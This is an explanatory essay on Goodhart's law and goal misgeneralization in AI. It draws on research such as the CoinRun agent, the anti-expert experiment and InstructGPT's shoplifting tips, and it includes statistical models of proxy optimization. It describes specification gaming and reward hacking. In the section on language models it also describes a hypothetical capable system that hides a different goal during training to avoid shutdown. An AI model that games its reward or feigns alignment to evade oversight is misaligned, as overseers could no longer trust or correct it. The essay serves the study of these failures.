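# Goodhart's Law and the Danger of Capable AI Systems with Wrong Goals

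## Proxies, goals and two ways to fail

Goodhart's law is an adage from economics that a measure which tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people use it as a target. AI safety researchers use the law to explain why a system can work very well and still produce a result nobody wanted. A delivery robot, for example, might stop on the pavement with its wheels locked and the parcel still inside. Or it might weave through a crowd, wait at the lights, climb a kerb and leave the parcel with a stranger three streets from the customer. The customer gets no parcel in either case, but in the first the company can see that something is wrong and knows where the parcel is, while in the second every part of the trip looks like a success.

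Researchers have long argued that failures like Tuesday's can do more harm than failures like Monday's, especially when the system is powerful. This argument is easy to overstate, so its terms need care.

### Terms

The intended objective is what the designers or users want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For the robot, it is roughly to get the parcel to the right person, soon and undamaged, without knocking anyone over. A training algorithm needs something it can compute, so designers use a proxy, a measurable or learned stand-in for the intended objective. One proxy would be the number of parcels that the robot drops at the address on file within an hour.

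In a capability failure, the system no longer acts competently toward any goal. It stops, gets stuck or acts at random. In a goal failure, the system still acts competently, but toward something other than the intended objective.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, calls behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, the system must also have been capable of the intended task in that situation, meaning that a better prompt or a little extra training would have been enough to make it do the task well. On this account, a robot whose map lacks the customer's street has a capability problem, even if it drives smoothly to the wrong door. The distinction matters for choosing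 a remedy, but the parcel is lost either way, so the broader definition of goal failure, without the capability condition, is more useful for comparing damage.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed this bot just as skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe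 its past reward. It scored well below zero, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Other researchers had already found the same pattern in the video game CoinRun.

### Three objectives and two gaps

Calling a goal "wrong" leaves open where it went wrong. Shah and colleagues borrow a scheme from Pedro Ortega and colleagues that separates three objectives:

- The ideal objective, or "wishes", is the good behaviour that the designers have in mind. For the robot: the parcel reaches the person it is for.
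- The design objective, or "blueprint", is what the designers actually use to build the system, such as a reward function. For the robot: one point for each parcel at the delivery address in the order.
- The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is whatever best describes what the system does. For the robot on Tuesday: parcels go to the address on the customer's bank card.

The ideal objective is the same as the intended objective. Either of the other two can be a proxy, since designers write some proxies down and training produces others. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a familiar example of a proxy that designers write down. They want a language model that responds sensibly to any prompt, so they train it to predict the next word of a text. CSET describes this proxy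 as powerful but far from perfect.

When the blueprint differs from the wishes, the failure is a misspecification, meaning that the reward or instruction was itself wrong or incomplete. If the robot's engineers had rewarded it for reaching the bank-card address because customers always fill in that field, Tuesday's trip would have earned the full reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), also at DeepMind, use the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers. A closely related term, reward hacking, means scoring well on the proxy in a way that does not serve the intended objective.

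Goal misgeneralization occurs when the blueprint is sound but the system's behaviour departs from it. The system pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though the training feedback was correct. Suppose instead that the engineers rewarded delivery to the right address, but every order in the trial period happened to go to the address on the customer's payment card. "Go to the delivery address" and "go to the card address" would then earn identical reward. If the system learned the second goal, it would deliver a birthday present to the buyer instead of the recipient.

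In practice, it can be hard to tell which of these failures has occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. If the people rating its answers had seen few harmful questions, the model may have learned from innocent ones to give informative answers, then done the same for harmful ones, which would be misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred harmful answers like this one, in which case the feedback was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The model's answer alone can't settle it, because either explanation would lead to the same answer.

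### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so many began to target the money supply instead. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and a property boom and bust. The British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as his own account.

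Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He was half joking. The same account describes the line as a throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart remarked that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. So the law has never been a theorem, and an argument about AI cannot treat it as one.

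Goodhart's Law has a mechanism. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) points out that the statistical regularities are real but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Turning the measure into a target changes those institutions. Banks and firms now have a reason to adjust their behaviour to the target, and the officials responsible for it have a reason to make it look met.

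The version that most people quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), she wrote about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since he said only that regularities tend to collapse. Neither sentence implies that anything gets worse apart from the measure. If a statistic stops predicting inflation, a central bank can no longer rely on it, but inflation may be no higher than before.

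Campbell's law goes further. In the 1970s, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, stated that relying heavily on a social indicator to make decisions corrupts the indicator and also damages the process it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples concerns police departments that are judged by the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act can bargain for a lighter sentence by confessing to other break-ins, perhaps including some he did not commit. False confessions inflate the statistic, and the police stop looking for the real burglars. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently.

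Writers on AI tend to use the term "Goodhart's law" for all of this. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the effects into four kinds. They apply the term to metrics that people have pushed until further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", and they suspect that wide use has made the term ambiguous. Most of the disagreement is about the difference between those two outcomes. An ineffective proxy wastes effort, while a harmful one leaves its users worse off than if they had stopped earlier, and perhaps worse off than if they had never started.

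In central banking, the banks and firms Goodhart described had their own interests and responded to the target deliberately. A machine learning system can respond to a target without having such interests, because training keeps whatever behaviour scores higher, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Wiener's warning

Warnings about giving machines the wrong goal predate Goodhart's law. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) urged people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want, and not just something that resembles it. His warning applies to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once started, because the machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that nobody has the information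 to step in before it finishes.

The machines in his examples all work. A bottle factory run for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory had jammed, he would have lost some orders but had no unsaleable stock. A learning machine trained on war games could win on points at the expense of national survival if the rules for victory don't match what the country wants.

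Wiener knew of draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning and play, so he did not expect people to keep pace with such machines in every task. He also thought an off switch was not enough, because someone has to know when to press it. He compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are.

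### The claim in four premises

Goodhart, Campbell and Wiener each supply part of an argument that has four premises. An experiment could provide evidence against any one premise without weakening the other three.

1. The proxy differs from the intended objective. The test is to look for outcomes that the proxy and the designers would rank differently. Manheim considers the problem unavoidable in some forms, given the nature of metrics. There are still tasks with next to no gap: if the designers of a chess program want it to win games, they can reward it for winning games.

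2. Optimization widens the gap. Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches for outcomes that score highly on its proxy. Researchers can raise it step by step and record the proxy and the intended objective side by side. If the two rise together all the way, the premise is false for that system.

3. The result can fall below the baseline. The baseline is how well the intended objective fares if the system does nothing, or if its makers leave it as it was before optimization. Testing this takes a further measurement, of the idle or unoptimized system. A proxy that has merely stopped helping does not meet the standard. The agent that followed the anti-expert does, since standing still would have scored higher.

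4. Working capabilities make the harm larger and harder to stop. Here the test is to hold the wrong goal fixed, vary the system's skill, and record both the damage and how long its overseers take to notice and halt it. One kind of skill deserves separate attention. Instrumental competence is skill at steps that are useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, and it serves a wrong goal as well as a right one.

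People who agree that proxies drift under optimization can still disagree about whether the drift does harm, and much of the dispute is about this. Shah and colleagues give a small example in which an agent does damage because it becomes more skilled. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees on a grid, where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was still clumsy, the grid usually held ten trees. Once it had learned to chop well, it usually cut them all down, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. In other runs, where trees could not regrow on an empty grid, they never returned.

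These are toy worlds, and Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization. They acknowledge that such examples give little information about how likely misgeneralization is in practice. The agent with the spheres is somewhat better evidence because it came from a separate project with other aims, though a researcher still had to introduce the anti-expert.

The four premises support the claim that a system with a wrong goal and intact capabilities can do more harm than the same system broken down, but not that it always will. A robot that flawlessly delivers a parcel to the house next door leaves the customer with a short walk, while one that locks its wheels on a railway crossing may derail a train. Standing still scored better than following the anti-expert because an idle agent lost nothing in that game, whereas a hospital patient who relies on a machine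 to breathe could die if it stopped.

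## Telling a wrong goal from a lost capability

A low score can come from a lost capability or a wrong goal. An agent in a video game can score zero because it got stuck, or because it ran skilfully to a place that gave no reward. Comparing the harm from the two failures requires a way to tell them apart, and researchers have proposed two formal tests. Both come from work on small agents whose behaviour people can watch, so a game is the easiest place to start.

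### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used it for what they believed to be the first explicit demonstration of an agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong objective. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, as in the standard game. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach.

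The agent mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level as competently as before. It touched the coin now and then, but only by accident on its way to the right. Shah and colleagues checked this by making the coin invisible when they repeated the experiment with ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes. The agent earned almost exactly the same reward as when it could see the coin.

The same game can also produce a capability failure. Slides for the 2022 version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, show an agent that can no longer play after the contrast of the image it receives changes, even though the coin is in its usual place.

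In the moved-coin test, Koch and colleagues sorted the failed runs by how they ended. They counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level, and as an objective failure if it missed the coin but reached the end. They also trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the levels. Objective failures became rarer as that share rose. Most of the drop came with the first 2%, which, judging by their chart, cut these failures to roughly a third.

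Capability failures seem to have become somewhat more common at the same time. One possible reason is that a coin in the middle of a level can sit in an awkward spot, so an agent that goes after it takes more risks. Another is that a few randomly placed coins teach an agent that running right doesn't always work, without teaching it what to do instead. In either case, a remedy for one kind of failure can turn some of those failures into the other kind.

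CoinRun shows that an agent can pursue a wrong goal, but gives no reason to think this is worse than losing a capability. According to *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings from the replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent that runs past the coin keeps dodging monsters until the episode times out with zero reward. An agent that is stuck behind a crate for the whole episode also gets zero reward.

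Koch and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. They trained one agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They trained another agent to seek a yellow gem, then had it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted the gem for.

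In a third game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

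### What goal did the agent learn?

"Reach the end of the level" is an observer's description of the CoinRun agent's goal, and it is less clear-cut on closer inspection. The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which helps train the actor by estimating how much reward is still to come. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates across 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

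Then they made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. This one kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor's behavior fit the goal "move right", although the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, which fit "get to the wall". In the training levels both goals would have led to the coin, so watching the agent there could not have distinguished them from each other or from the intended objective.

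The claim that a system "has" a wrong goal is only as good as the range of situations in which someone has tested it.

### Agents and devices

The 2021 paper used an informal standard, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance," under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. The standard needs some limits, because an observer can always invent a goal that fits the behavior. For example, a robot spinning in circles could be said to have the goal of spinning in circles.

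Langosco and colleagues replaced the informal standard with a calculation, using a method by Laurent Orseau and two co-authors. The calculation compares how well two explanations predict a system's recorded path. In the first, the system is an agent that has some goal and usually takes the best available step toward it. In the second, it is a device, like a thermostat, that follows a fixed rule linking what it currently senses to an action, regardless of where the action leads.

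Nobody knows in advance which goal the agent might have or how often it slips. The method therefore averages over the possibilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

R is a possible goal, and η(R) is its weight before anyone has seen the path. p_ε(τ | R) is the probability of the path if the system heads for R but moves at random a fraction ε of the time. The agent probability, p_agt(τ), is the average of p_ε(τ | R) over goals, weighted by η(R). The device probability, p_dev(τ), is the same kind of average over fixed rules. If the two explanations start with equal odds, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

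A failure counts as goal misgeneralization when the agent explanation predicts the behavior better and the reward is low. A test on a 20-by-20 grid shows that both conditions are necessary. Koch and colleagues wrote four kinds of path by hand to imitate a system trained to reach one fixed square. The list of possible goals had one for each square the system could reach. In the results below, a smaller number in the middle columns means a better prediction.

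| Path on the grid | Agent, −log p | Device, −log p | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its old place, system walks to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, system walks to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, system wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, system walks to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The wandering system is easy to identify because the device explanation predicts its path about fourteen times as well as the agent explanation does. But the system that walks to the wrong square and the one that walks to the right square both get 0.9999 from the calculation, so only the reward distinguishes them.

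The check is modest, because the researchers constructed the paths to be clear examples and the list of goals was short and obvious. In a larger world, it is hard to decide which goals to list or how much weight to give each, and the computation soon becomes intractable, as they acknowledge. The division into agents and devices also fits poorly when several agents act together.

The distinction could be unclear even in CoinRun. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" judges the agent to be goal-directed based on its behaviour and on probes of the critic. But "keep going right, and jump when something is in the way" is close to the kind of fixed rule that the device explanation describes. A full calculation might still favour the agent explanation, given how many different obstacles the agent handles, but this is less obvious than it looks in the videos.

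### What the system could have done

Shah and colleagues instead start by asking whether the system could have done the intended task. In their account, the failure arises because training searches for model parameters that score well on the training data. Two settings of the parameters can score equally well there and still behave differently on new data, so which one emerges depends on chance and on the biases of the learning method.

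Under their formal definition, a model is capable of task X in a situation if tuning it to do X well there would be quick compared with learning X from scratch. In goal misgeneralization, the model is capable of the intended task in this sense but, without tuning, performs some other task well instead.

The definition doesn't involve rewards or moving through a world, so it applies to any system that learns. The paper's smallest example is an assistant that books flights for a user, Alice. She strongly prefers non-stop flights, dislikes flying at night and would rather pay less. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It searches for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices. The table shows one of those choices, scored with her true weights and with weights the assistant might learn.

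| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score (weights −1, −5, −3) | Learned score (weights 1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

Alice picked flight A, and both sets of weights ranked A first. In her other past choice, she also picked the non-stop flight over two flights with a stop. The feedback was correct, but it didn't show whether she likes spending money or flying at night. Using the learned weights, the assistant acts as though she enjoys both, so when given a new list of flights, it books the one she would like least.

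The paper assumes for this example that changing the three weights counts as quick tuning. Under that assumption, the assistant was capable of serving Alice well, so its failure is goal misgeneralization.

The two tests give different results for another customer, Bob, who wants the trip with the fewest daytime flights. The assistant has no way to count daytime flights, so no choice of weights would make it pick trips on that basis. Suppose that Bob's past choices also happened to be the cheapest on offer. The assistant then learns to save money, and when it finds a cheap trip made up of two daytime flights, it books that trip.

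If we apply Langosco and colleagues' test for games to flights, this is goal misgeneralization, because the goal of saving money predicts the booking perfectly and the booking serves Bob badly. For Shah and colleagues, it is a capability failure, because the assistant could not have done what Bob wanted without a new input.

The stricter verdict leads to the right repair, since Alice's assistant needs more varied examples of her choices, whereas more examples would not help Bob's. But the verdict depends on how much tuning counts as quick. Shah and colleagues set no threshold and call their definition of capability provisional. A team with a larger tuning budget could reclassify some capability failures as goal failures even though the system had not changed.

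### Flipped vision and the wrong guide

The most direct comparison of the two failures uses the agent that visits coloured spheres. The Cultural General Intelligence Team described this agent in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a paper on learning by watching others. The agent could follow a human player through a course it had never seen, then repeat the route after the human had left.

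The agent learned to do this beside an expert bot that sometimes dropped out partway through an episode, so remembering the route helped it earn reward. That reward depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres, not on following the bot as such. Training also included an exercise in predicting where the bot stood relative to the agent, which may have made following easier to learn.

The rules of the game explain much of the result. An agent that enters a wrong sphere loses one point and must then carry on as if that sphere had been its first. It scores zero for going back into the sphere it has just left, and it loses no points if it stays out of the spheres altogether.

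Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds 32 metres square, with five spheres and randomly generated obstacles. They paired it with the expert, a bot that moved at random, and the anti-expert, running each pairing with 100 random seeds. Each partner now stayed for the whole episode. When paired with the anti-expert, the agent's score was negative and far below the score from random moves. An agent stuck in one place, as happened with the flipped view, enters no more wrong spheres and so stops losing points.

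The agent loses more points because it navigates well. It crosses difficult ground to follow the anti-expert to each sphere, and each time it receives another penalty. A clumsier follower would have reached fewer spheres and lost fewer points. This is a small example of a more general argument by Koch and colleagues. They think a capability failure can do only as much damage as an accident from incompetence, such as a self-driving car failing to brake, whereas an agent with a wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly. The damage from an accident like that is limited, but it can still be terrible.

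Two features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. Without the game's penalties, both failures would have ended near zero, as they do in CoinRun. The anti-expert is also about the worst possible guide, because it is wrong at every step. Few wrong goals in ordinary use would be so exactly opposed to the intended one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a goal failure would fall below the baseline elsewhere.

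A critic could also fairly argue that the agent lacks a skill rather than the right goal, because it never learned to drop a bad guide and find the order by trial and error. DeepMind (2022) stresses that the agent can observe its negative reward, but the agent could observe it without knowing how to respond. The expert always took the right route in training, so the agent had no occasion to learn that a partner could be misleading.

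The objection has little force under Langosco and colleagues' test, which is met because "follow the partner" predicts the agent's path and the reward is low. It matters more under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, which depends on whether brief tuning would supply the missing behaviour. They point out that the agent can still cross the terrain and imitate a partner, and they think it would be straightforward in principle for it to notice that it is visiting the wrong spheres. They support this with an argument rather than a tuning run, so the wrong-goal label is less certain than the agent's negative score.

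### Varied training as a remedy

If a wrong goal persists because an agent earns as much reward by pursuing it as by pursuing the right one, the obvious remedy is to train in situations where the wrong goal earns it less. The 2% of CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin did this. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. In the test levels, the agent then went for the coin wherever it was, even far to the left of any coin it had seen in training. For the agent with the spheres, the Cultural General Intelligence Team suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn whom to follow.

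Training can lack variety simply because the episodes are too short. In another small game by Shah and colleagues, an agent gathers apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200, then tested them all on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short episodes had rarely encountered the game without them. After destroying the monsters, these agents kept collecting shields they no longer needed, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

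The agents still paid some attention to apples. Their behaviour fell somewhere between "prefer shields when monsters are present" and "always prefer shields", which suggests that a goal can be wrong to varying degrees. Training on 100 steps was enough to remove the problem almost entirely.

Everyone who made these fixes already knew which feature to vary, which is much harder to know outside a game. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that scheduled Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" would have led to the same bookings for years, and nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data. Many other conditions, such as the absence of a major world war, stay constant throughout training, and a designer can't vary them all.

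Varied training can make this kind of goal failure possible, but it can also help prevent it. Koch and colleagues list diverse training among the prerequisites for the failure, because an agent that sees too little of the world tends to memorize sequences of actions and breaks down as soon as something changes. The CoinRun agent had seen 100,000 layouts, enough to make it a good player almost anywhere, but the coin was always in the same position. The failure can occur when training is broad enough to produce general skill but holds constant the one thing that would have distinguished the intended goal from the learned one.

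Some wrong goals are also easier to learn than others. Koch and colleagues expect an agent to be more likely to learn a proxy when the proxy is simpler than the true reward, provides reward more often, or is easier to predict. Keys fit the second description, since the agent came across them before it could open any chest. Designers could use this list to decide which features to vary first, but not to determine when they have varied them enough.

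### Why language models blur the line

A language model's goal is harder to see than that of an agent that runs toward a wall. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of simple sums. Each sum had two unknowns, written as letters, and the computer in the examples asked for their values before it answered. Given new sums with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions. When a sum had no unknowns, it tended to ask a question anyway. When told to "Evaluate 6 + 2", it replied "What's 6?", and after the user typed 6, it gave the correct answer, 8.

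Gopher could evidently add 6 and 2, and the prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. One could equally say the model was copying the format of its examples, which all contained questions. Both descriptions predict the same replies here, and it isn't clear that one describes a goal and the other only a habit.

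InstructGPT's tips for stealing from a grocery store raise a different problem because the feedback is uncertain. The diagnosis depends on how the people rating its answers would have scored a polite refusal. The same question arises with reward hacking by newer language-model agents.

One of InstructGPT's authors guessed, in a private exchange with Shah and colleagues, that the ratings were probably quite noisy, with some raters preferring harmful answers and others marking them down. If so, the feedback on these answers was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, and the failure doesn't fit neatly under either misgeneralization or misspecification.

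The capability condition also causes problems. Shah and colleagues count a better prompt as a form of quick tuning, and language models respond so readily to prompts that there are few ordinary tasks we could confidently say they can't do. InstructGPT would very likely have refused to answer the question about stealing if the prompt had told it not to help with crimes. By this standard, many bad answers meet the capability condition, and the diagnosis then depends mainly on whether the answer serves some other goal that anyone can state. A long, muddled reply may serve no such goal, even if parts of it are highly competent.

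It is also harder to show that a model cannot do a task than that it does not try to. One successful prompt shows that the model can do the task, but even after a hundred failed prompts, the next one might work. Training the model on a few examples is a stronger test. If its performance rises much faster than that of a model learning the task from scratch, it probably had most of the ability already. This comparison is essential because enough training would eventually teach the task to a model that had never been able to do it.

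Both tests also need a situation in which the intended goal and the system's actual goal already lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical, very capable systems. One does the task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal but behaves identically throughout training because it knows that its overseers may shut it down if it misbehaves. Applied to the training record, either test would classify both systems as skilled, goal-directed and well rewarded.

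## How optimizing a proxy turns a small error into harm

A system with a slightly wrong goal can still do a lot of good. A student who studies only to pass exams usually learns something, and most proxies people rely on are worth having. Researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out when optimizing a proxy harder makes the outcome worse, and when it makes the outcome worse than not optimizing at all. Their conclusions depend heavily on each model's assumptions.

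### Four ways a proxy comes apart

The four kinds of Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's list have different mechanisms:

- Regressional: a score is part intended objective and part error, so choosing the highest score also chooses a lucky error. The student with the top mark in an exam is probably a little less able than the mark suggests.
- Extremal: the proxy tracked the objective over the range people had seen, but optimization pushes into a range where the relationship no longer holds. More water helps a houseplant until its roots rot.
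- Causal: the proxy and the objective move together, but changing the proxy directly does nothing to the objective. Cooling the thermometer does not bring down a fever.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims finds out what the proxy is and exploits it. Once a search engine ranks pages by the number of links to them, people start selling links.

Goodhart's example of banks and Campbell's example of police departments are mostly adversarial. The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate because it requires only an imperfect measurement, and can occur without an adversary or unfamiliar conditions.

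### Picking the best of many

Suppose a buyer has to choose one of n candidates, which might be used cars, job applicants or trained versions of an AI model. Each has a true value V, but the buyer sees only a score, V + E, where E is a measurement error. V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The buyer takes the candidate with the highest score.

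Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a candidate that scores s has an expected true value of s/2.

| Candidates | Expected winning score | Winner's expected true value | Best true value on offer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner is worth only half its score, so the buyer is disappointed every time. But a candidate picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and a wider search still finds a better candidate. A buyer who understands the problem can correct for it by halving the scores.

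El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a more general version. They keep only the top fraction of candidates by score, shrink that fraction, and measure how well score and goal correlate among the remaining candidates. With normal errors the correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors are a fifth as large as the spread of the goal, the score stays informative until the selection is stricter than roughly one candidate in 270,000. Even beyond that point, the average goal value of the selected group keeps rising. The falling correlation only means that the score has become a poor guide to which of the remaining candidates is best.

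So far the error has had nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped that assumption while keeping both quantities normal. Write G for the goal, with variance a, and ξ for the error, with variance b. Their covariance is c, and the score is M = G + ξ. Among candidates that score above a high bar m, the expected goal is approximately

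E[G | M > m] ≈ m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The term a + c is the covariance between the goal and the score. So with normal distributions, if the score correlates positively with the goal before selection, selecting on it never becomes harmful on average, however strict the selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign", and they guarantee it by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. Without that assumption, selection can do harm. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point on the bar lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. However, the score in this example was negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so anyone who checked the correlation would have known not to use it.

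### When the errors have heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Many real quantities, such as city sizes and swings in financial markets, have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values occur far more often.

The table shows why the tail matters. It compares a candidate worth 1 with a candidate worth 0 and shows how many times as likely the better one is to clear a given bar. The three kinds of error are a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error that is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5).

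| Bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

When errors are normally distributed, raising the selection threshold separates good candidates from bad ones more and more sharply. When errors are exponential, raising it stops helping. When errors follow a power law, raising it undoes the benefit, because almost every candidate that passes a very high threshold does so because of a huge error, and good candidates are barely more likely than bad ones to have one.

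El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved results that match this pattern for goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under exponential errors, the average goal of the selected candidates rises and then stays flat. Under power-law errors, it rises at first, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the average of the whole pool, so the search ends up no better than picking at random. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa reached the same conclusion for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the goal, in a 2023 series of posts called *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. With Adrià Garriga-Alonso, they later applied it to language models, where a common penalty for straying from the original model does not remove the problem.

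El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with power-law errors and a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, selecting more strictly than the top half or so can already be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to the top 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995, which few measures of anything people care about come close to.

These figures depend on the goal having a hard upper limit. When the goal can also take extreme values, stricter selection keeps improving it for longer. In one of their examples, the goal followed a power law with a thinner tail than the error's, and it began to fall only when selection reached about one candidate in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the problem disappears, because the top scores increasingly belong to candidates that are exceptional on the goal itself. This may be why picking the best-selling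 songs is a fairly good way to find popular music, since the differences in popularity are far larger than the counting errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a "strong" Goodhart's law when more optimization lowers the goal. The selected candidates are then worse than a gentler selection would have found. An independent error, however heavy its tail, can erase all the benefit of the search, but in the limit it cannot make the average result worse than picking candidates at random.

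### When the errors are largest where the outcomes are worst

Optimizing a proxy can push the goal below the baseline only if the error depends on the goal in a particular way. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the best possible goal value is 0 and worse values are exponentially rarer. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value, so ordinary statistics would not show the dependence. The errors differ only in their tails, which get slightly heavier as the goal value gets worse.

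As the score needed for selection rises, the selected candidates come increasingly from the worst outcomes, where the tail is heaviest in this case. Their expected goal value eventually falls without limit. The usual check, the overall correlation between score and goal, would not reveal the problem. For example, the correlation is 0.995 if the errors are a tenth as large as the spread of the goal.

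This takes very strict selection, though. In this example, a goal value of −9 is about 8,000 times rarer than a value near 0, and the heavier tail at −9 has to offset that rarity before such outcomes dominate.

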